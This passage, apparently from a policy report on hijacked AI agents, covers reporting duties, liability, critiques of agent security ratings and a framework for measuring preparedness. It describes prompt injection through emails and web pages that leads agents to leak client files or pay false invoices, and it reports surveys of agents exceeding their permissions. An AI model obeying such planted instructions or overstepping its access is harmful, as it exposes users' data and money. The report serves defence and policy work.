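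So far, NIST has produced mostly drafts and plans. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, which is open for comment until 18 December. It is also publishing a series of posts on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so this work could eventually affect how the government protects its own agents.

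In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents misbehave, including a recommendation to notify the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which nobody instructed the agent to take the harmful action. Under a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, so a hijacking alone is not a control incident. The distinction makes technical sense, and a hijacking can still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but the newest US advice on reporting agent incidents mostly leaves hijacking aside. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues more broadly that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

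California's SB 53 is binding, but it applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An agent leaking one company's email would fall far short of this definition.

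### Advice from cyber agencies and OWASP

The most direct official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together. It describes how malicious prompts in phishing emails could get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data.

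Many of the products described earlier are hard to reconcile with that advice. For example, an assistant that reads all of a company's mail has broad access to sensitive data by design. The agencies also recommend prompt injection filters, an approved list of tools, human approval for important decisions and thorough logs. The guidance is not legally binding, but a court or regulator might later treat it as evidence of what reasonable care required.

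The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of the most serious security risks in software. Prompt injection comes first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The first item on its 2026 list for agents is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which an attacker uses untrusted content to redirect an agent (Trent, 2026, *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). Both lists are voluntary, but a customer can make them binding on a supplier by contract.

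### A hijacked assistant leaks a client's file

Suppose a small law firm in Ireland uses an email assistant in a desktop app. One company made the assistant using another company's model. A stranger's email hijacks the assistant, which sends the stranger a client's file containing bank details and a copy of their passport.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
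| Law firm | Irish Data Protection Commission | 72 hours | It learns of a leak that may put someone at risk |
| Law firm | The client | Without undue delay | The risk to the client is high |
| Assistant's maker | Law firm | Without undue delay | It handles the data for the firm and learns of the leak |
| Assistant's maker | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | It has reliable evidence that an attacker exploited the product |
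| Assistant's maker | Affected users | No fixed deadline | The same |
| Model maker | AI Office | Without undue delay; 15 days under the voluntary code | Unclear |

The firm's duties are the clearest because, under data protection law, they depend on what happened to the data, not on how the attacker got it. The firm must report the leak even if it never learns that a planted instruction caused it.

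The assistant's maker may be less sure whether it has to report. If the firm complains, the maker has to work out whether an attacker exploited its product or the assistant made a mistake. A maker that keeps poor logs may never have the evidence that would require it to report, which gives makers a reason to log less.

The model maker may not have to report anything. Under the AI Act, only makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights, so the leak could count. But someone would have to link it to the model rather than to the app around it.

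If the firm were in California, state law would still require it to tell the client about the leak, within 30 days. Professional rules for lawyers may also require this. The firm would have to notify the state's attorney general only if the breach affected more than 500 California residents. If the assistant's maker was holding the file and discovered the leak, it would have to tell the firm. But neither SB 53 nor the state's breach law would require the maker to tell the government that an attacker had hijacked its product.

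Small changes to the facts can remove duties in Europe too. If the file held only a company's confidential prices, data protection law would not apply. If the firm used the assistant through a website, the Cyber Resilience Act might not apply. If nobody noticed the leak, none of the deadlines would start. This last gap is probably the largest, because Li and colleagues found that users seldom notice a hijacking.

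### Who bears the loss?

The client can claim compensation from the law firm under data protection law. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about hackers who took people's records from Bulgaria's tax authority. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. It also held that fear of misuse can count as damage. A firm that had given an assistant access to every client's file, against official advice, might find it hard to prove that its measures were appropriate.

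The firm could then try to recover its loss from the assistant's maker, but their contract may limit it to a small amount. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US consumers, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Large business customers can often negotiate better terms.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some consumers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makers can't use a contract to exclude their liability under the directive. They remain liable even if an attacker contributed to the harm by exploiting a defect. If the case is too technical for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

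But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose hijacked agent deleted their family photos could have a claim, but someone whose agent leaked their email or sent their savings to a thief probably could not, because the directive doesn't cover privacy violations or purely financial losses. The law firm couldn't use the directive, because only individuals can claim.

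Courts will also have to decide when an agent that obeys a planted instruction is defective. The test is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. A maker could argue that nobody can expect complete protection from a problem that experts consider unsolved. A victim could answer that the maker knew this and still gave the agent access to the victim's files. The victim's argument will be stronger if the maker advertised the agent as safe or left out a common safeguard.

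Payment rules may offer more protection than product liability, but they assume that either the customer or a thief ordered the payment. In the US, Regulation E can limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised bank transfer to $50 if they report it promptly. But a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave account access to the person who made it. A bank could argue that connecting an agent to the account counts as giving such access, while the customer could argue that the order came from the attacker.

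Under EU rules, a bank generally has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent. It is unclear whether switching off an agent's approval prompts would count as gross negligence. Cryptocurrency transfers generally have no comparable protection, so the recovery of most of the tokens from Grok's wallet didn't depend on such rules.

Insurance may not cover the resulting losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A data leak would more often fall under a separate cyber policy. Some policies that cover fraudulent payments require the fraudster to have deceived an employee, so they may not cover a company whose AI agent is deceived into paying a false invoice.

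No published judgment seems to settle who must pay for the damage when an attacker hijacks an AI agent. In the closest well-known case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This suggests that a company can't escape liability by blaming its AI, but the case involved no attacker.

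### Should testing and reporting be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that makers hold most of the evidence and have little reason to share it. A maker that reports a quiet data theft risks its reputation, while a competitor that says nothing appears safer. A legal duty would apply to both. It would also let authorities warn other makers, which matters because attacks that work on the most resistant models often work on others, as Dziemian and colleagues found.

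Reports need careful handling because a description of a working attack on one product could help criminals attack many. In its request for information, the centre asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this risk by requiring reports to go to authorities first and letting the receiving team delay sharing them in exceptional cases.

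Another objection is that makers would have to report too much. An agent that reads millions of pages will sometimes obey a prank, and if makers had to report every case within 24 hours, the serious ones would be hard to pick out. Requiring reports only for hijackings that exposed private data, moved money or ran an attacker's code would avoid most of this problem. Attacks that nobody detects would still go unreported unless makers also had to keep records of what their agents had read.

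Compulsory testing is harder to design. Customers would benefit from comparable results, which makers don't currently provide. But CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. A test written into law would change slowly, and makers would have a strong incentive to train their models to pass it. Legal duties can also be delayed if the standards needed to meet them aren't ready, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

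It is also unclear who should do the testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) points out that an unsafe configuration can turn a small manipulation into a wider breach. The Forum represents model makers, which gain if responsibility falls on their customers, but its point agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the software around a model can greatly change the success rate of attacks. Requiring tests only of models by law would miss much of the risk, but requiring them for every deployment would burden small firms that have no security staff.

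A company could follow detailed rules for safeguards exactly and still have an agent that is easy to hijack. For example, cyber agencies recommend lists of approved tools, but the security researcher Ariel Fogel said such lists made some attacks easier because they already allowed the commands the attacker needed (Poireault).

The case for a narrow reporting duty is therefore stronger than the case for a fixed test. Regulators can require reports without knowing in advance which defences work, and the EU already has a platform to receive them. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge whether makers will report hijacked agents under it.

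## What should an assessment of preparedness measure?

An assessment of preparedness should measure how likely a hijacking is in a particular deployment, how much harm it could do, and how quickly the organisation would notice and recover. Published ratings mostly cover what is easier to measure, such as what agent makers disclose and how confident security staff feel. None of the ratings described here tested an agent by attacking it.

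### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It covers 45 fields for each agent, such as its tools, approval settings and outside testing, and a second person checked every entry. The agents' makers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four makers gave substantive comments. Two of the researchers received stipends from MATS, a research programme.

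Eight of the fields concern safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents were empty. The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses (66% empty) and browser agents (60%). The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only nine agents had documented sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, though on some business platforms a customer cannot stop one agent without stopping all of them.

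A field in the index is empty if the researchers found no information, even if the maker did safety work. A filled field doesn't show that an agent is safe, because terrible test results would fill it just as excellent ones would. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, which is better evidence of Anthropic's openness than of the product's safety. The index also leaves out agents that do only one kind of work, and it predates ChatGPT Work and the switch to Auto Mode as Claude Code's default.

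### Scores for 100 agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ; Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) covers more agents, 100 in total, and rates each on how easily an attacker could compromise it, how much damage could follow, and how good its defences are. Only 11% had a wide attack surface and strong defences, while 40% had a wide attack surface and weak defences. Of all the agents, 98% met the three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

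Adversa AI scored AI agents without showing them a hostile document. Its *AIRQ Introduction* explains that a series of AI models read public documents about each agent, described its default settings and calculated the scores. People reviewed the results that the system flagged and approved the final set. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported these results as showing that only 11% of agents "survive" a hostile document.

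Outsiders can check little of the evidence, since only 17% of the points for defences rested on public evidence. Adversa AI limits the points for any defence it can't verify. This gives makers a reason to publish more, but a low score may reflect secrecy rather than weakness.

The scoring has problems of its own. An agent can earn up to three points for each of five defences, and a total of seven out of 15 counts as strong. An agent with no isolation at all can therefore qualify on the strength of its filters, approvals and logs. The combined score is stranger:

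score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

Here A is the attack surface and B the possible damage, both from 1 to 10, and D is the total for defences. When D is 7, the score equals B. Two agents with the same attack surface and seven points for defences, but damage ratings of 3 and 8, would therefore score 3 and 8. Under Adversa AI's guide to the scores, the first is "high risk" and the second "minimal risk", although the second could do far more damage. Adversa AI designed the score to show how much capability a company can take on when the defences match it, so a more powerful agent can score higher. A buyer who treats the score as a measure of safety could choose the more dangerous agent.

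Some of Neelou and colleagues' main findings result partly from their method. They report that tool use explains 76% of the variation in possible damage, but their damage rating already includes the ability to run code. They calculated their estimate that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk about 2.6 times from the scores, not from attacks on sandboxed agents.

Adversa AI leads the AIRQ project and sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if buyers think most agents are poorly defended. People from NIST, OWASP, Cisco and CrowdStrike also contributed. AIRQ is most useful as a list of questions for a buyer, including what an agent can reach and which protections are off by default.

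A smaller project shows how fragile ratings based on documents can be. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 30 open-source agents from 0 to 7, based on their code and documentation. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Algen.AI, capped ratings at level 2 unless they had evidence from actual runs. Seventeen agents reached level 1 and one reached level 2. The other 12 got no rating because the models had not seen the necessary files.

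In AgentStripes, 27 of 30 results stayed the same when the model judges rated the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw. Adversa AI says its own system gives very similar scores when it starts from the same evidence, but the AgentStripes result suggests this is weak reassurance, because the choice of evidence may matter more than how consistently the models rate it.

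### What organisations say about themselves

Surveys cover real deployments, not just products, but they depend on what security staff know and are willing to admit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) found that 68% of respondents were highly confident they could see which agents their organisation was running, yet 82% in the past year had discovered an agent they didn't know about.

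*Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a similar gap. Of 202 IT and security leaders at large organisations, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents just the access their tasks required. Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence, which helped publish the survey, thinks such confidence usually means a company has a policy and people follow it (SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*). A policy doesn't limit an agent unless someone also changes its permissions.

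Two more surveys add relevant evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) is based on one. The other is the UK government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and the Home Office, 2026).

| Survey | Sample | Main result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% had found unknown agents | Token Security paid and helped write the questions |
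| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions | Zenity paid and helped write the questions |
| Lagonsin, September 2026 | 202 leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | 33% gave agents only the access they needed | Cequence and Enterprise Management Associates |
| DSIT and the Home Office, August–December 2025 | Representative sample of UK businesses and charities | Of businesses using or considering AI, 24% had ways to manage its cyber risks | UK government |

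Token Security, Zenity and Cequence all sell products for the problems these surveys describe. The government survey has a better sample and is not tied to a product, but its questions cover AI in general, so it can't show how many businesses control their agents.

In the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys, 65% and 47% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. These figures are consistent with the very short list of confirmed hijackings, because an agent can cause an incident without an attacker. The Alliance's examples include a purchasing agent that emails a supplier when it was only supposed to suggest one. The figures aren't evidence of a rise between the surveys, because the questions and respondents differed.

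Companies also use maturity models, which rate an organisation from beginner to expert. *The CASE Framework* (2026) points out that these models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. A company could raise its rating by appointing a committee and training its staff, and still leave an agent with unlimited access to a bank account.

### Eight things to measure

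Ordinary security practice covers much of what these ratings miss. Security teams list what they have to protect, test it, assume that some attacks will succeed, and rehearse their response. Applying this practice to agents gives eight items to measure.

| Item | Evidence that would satisfy it | Public today? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and permissions | A current list of agents, owners, accounts and tools, checked against sign-in records | Only survey answers |
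| Exposure to outside content | Counts of the emails, pages and files that agents read, and the share with planted instructions | Only estimates of the share for public web pages |
| Adaptive testing on each surface | Attack success rates for the finished agent, by attempt and by scenario, and the share of ordinary tasks completed | Partly, and mostly from Anthropic |
| Worst harm from one hijacking | An exercise that assumes an attacker controls the agent and traces everything it can reach | Partly for products, not for deployments |
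| Time to detect | A drill that times how long staff take to notice a harmless test hijacking | Only survey answers |
| Time to patch | Dates of the report and the fix, and a retest with new variants of the attack | For some flaws that researchers published |
| Ability to undo | A timed test of restoring files, stopping payments and cutting off access | Almost nothing |
| Reporting | The number of hijackings found, how the organisation looked for them and whom it told | Almost nothing |

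The inventory comes first because nobody can test or switch off an agent they don't know about. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran with the company Strata, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their agents and 8% had no list. Neelou and colleagues recommend recording which systems each agent signs in to, what data it can read or change, where it can send data, and whether it uses an employee's account or its own. An agent with its own account is easier to investigate because the logs separate its actions from the employee's. An agent that nobody retires can keep its access, but only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

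Counting what an agent reads should be fairly easy, because the harness handles every email and page before the model does. Estimating how many of them contain planted instructions is harder. A company can't rely on its filter's count, since that leaves out the attacks the filter misses. People could check a random sample instead, though the sample would need to be very large if attacks are rare.

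Tests are most useful when they are run on the agent a company uses. Neelou and colleagues advise scoring each agent twice, once with the maker's default settings and once as the customer has set it up. They also recommend repeating the assessment every quarter and after each major release. Even thorough tests may miss attacks that take effect slowly. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that carry over from one session to another, for example when an agent saves a planted instruction to its memory and obeys it weeks later. A test that resets the agent after every task can't detect these attacks.

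The big advantage of the worst-harm exercise over testing is that nobody has to guess how an attacker will word an instruction. Its result stays valid when new attacks appear and changes only when the agent's access changes. But the exercise has to cover indirect access, such as through the shared files that exposed Cline's publishing keys.

Surveys suggest that detection is poor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents to the Zenity survey took five hours or longer to detect and respond to an agent incident, which is too slow to stop a payment or a leak. Actual performance is probably worse, because respondents could not report times for incidents they never noticed. Only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. In another survey, of 235 security leaders at large companies, only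 5% felt prepared to handle a compromised agent (Dataconomy). Security leaders seem much more confident about the access they have given agents than about noticing when something goes wrong.

A drill would produce better evidence than another survey, and it would also test the response, which many organisations have yet to plan. Only 25% of UK businesses have a formal plan for cyber incidents of any kind, though 76% of large ones do. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes response plans specific to AI as still "nascent". Such a plan needs steps that an ordinary one may lack, and Neelou and colleagues list ending the agent's session, withdrawing its access to every connected system and tracing all its actions.

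An assessment should measure a maker's time to patch up to the point when new variants of the attack fail, rather than to the first fix, because several quick fixes to agents soon failed. Customers usually can't repair the agent, so a more useful measure for them is how long they take to switch it off. By then, the damage may be impossible to undo. Neelou and colleagues estimate that 38% of the agents they scored can complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could respond. They based this estimate on documents, but a company could easily check whether its own agent can do this.

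Reporting matters because other organisations can't learn from attacks they never hear about. Among UK businesses that identified a breach or attack of any kind, 40% reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the business. The reports that EU law now requires from makers go to authorities, not to the public. Even a maker that found no hijackings could usefully publish that result if it explained how it had searched.

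Averaging these eight items would be misleading, because excellent logs don't make up for an agent that can empty a bank account. Naik and colleagues instead set minimum requirements for each level, and in their trial these minimums, rather than the weights in the score, determined the results. An assessment could likewise fail any deployment in which one hijacking could do more harm than the organisation can bear.

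### Estimating the number of hijackings

Three of the quantities above give a rough estimate of how many hijackings to expect:

expected hijackings = items read × share carrying an attack × success rate

The table applies this to an agent that reads random web pages and to one whose owner is the target of an email campaign. The share for web pages comes from Khodayari and colleagues' crawl. The success rates are assumptions within the range that tests have found for fairly resistant models.

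| | Random web pages | Targeted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Items read | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share carrying an attack | 1 in 124,000 | All of them |
| Success rate per attack | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected hijackings | 0.8 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 55% | 86% |

A thousand emails are therefore more dangerous than ten million web pages, even though the agent reading the emails is five times as resistant. Most instructions on the web are also harmless. In the crawl, only about 1% of them tried to obtain secrets or contained commands that would delete files. If agents obeyed those as often as the rest, an agent would be hijacked in this way roughly once for every billion random pages it read.

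The estimate assumes that the agent reads pages at random, but a scammer can push a page up the search results. It also assumes that the agent reads all 1,000 emails, that no filter removes any, and that each email has the same, independent chance of success. The true chance could be much lower than 86% if all the emails use the same trick, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

The number of hijackings matters less than what each one costs. If the web agent only writes summaries, and a spoiled summary wastes $10 of someone's time, its expected loss over ten million pages is about $8. If each hijacking of the email agent leads to one payment at its limit of $50,000, its expected loss is $100,000. Halving the success rate would cut this to $50,000, while lowering the payment limit to $500 would cut it to $1,000.

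The payment limit is also the only number here that the company knows for certain. It can't know how many attackers will write to its agent, and a success rate from last month's tests may not hold against next month's attacks. Stolen data is harder to value in money, but a company can still decide which files the agent may open. Expected losses can be low even when a rare attack would be disastrous, so a company needs to consider separately whether it could survive the worst case.

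### Two deployments compared

Two agents might use the same model for different jobs. The first is a research assistant that reads public web pages and writes summaries for one employee. It has no connected accounts and isn't signed in to any sites. The second works for a finance department, where it reads the department's email, pays suppliers' invoices and runs unsupervised overnight.

| Item | Research assistant | Invoice agent |
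|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One agent with no access to accounts | Access to a mailbox, accounting software and a bank account, each of which needs an owner |
| Exposure | Many pages, few of them hostile | Fewer items, but anyone can email it |
| Testing | The maker's browsing results may be enough | Adaptive tests of the finished agent, including false invoices |
| Worst harm | A misleading summary | Large payments to a thief and a leak of the department's email |
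| Time to detect | A few days may be acceptable | Before a payment leaves the bank |
| Time to patch | The employee can stop using it | Staff need a way to switch it off at night |
| Ability to undo | Throw the summary away | The bank may not recover the money, and nobody can recall leaked email |
| Reporting | Tell the maker | Tell the maker and the bank, and possibly regulators and the people whose data leaked |

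The research assistant could pass a sound assessment today with very little extra work, though it would still be a poor basis for a major decision. Its rating would no longer hold once the employee connected a mailbox, so an assessment has to apply to a particular set of permissions, not to a product.

The invoice agent should fail the assessment however well its model does in tests. Even an attack success rate of 0.2% is too high, because anyone can email the agent and one successful attack could cost more than the agent saves in a year. The company could make the agent much safer by letting it prepare payments but not send them, and by having an employee confirm any new bank details by calling a number already on file. This would also stop many false invoices that fool the agent without hijacking it. The department's email would still be at risk, so the company would also have to stop the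 agent from sending anything to addresses an employee hasn't approved, and close the other routes by which data could leave.
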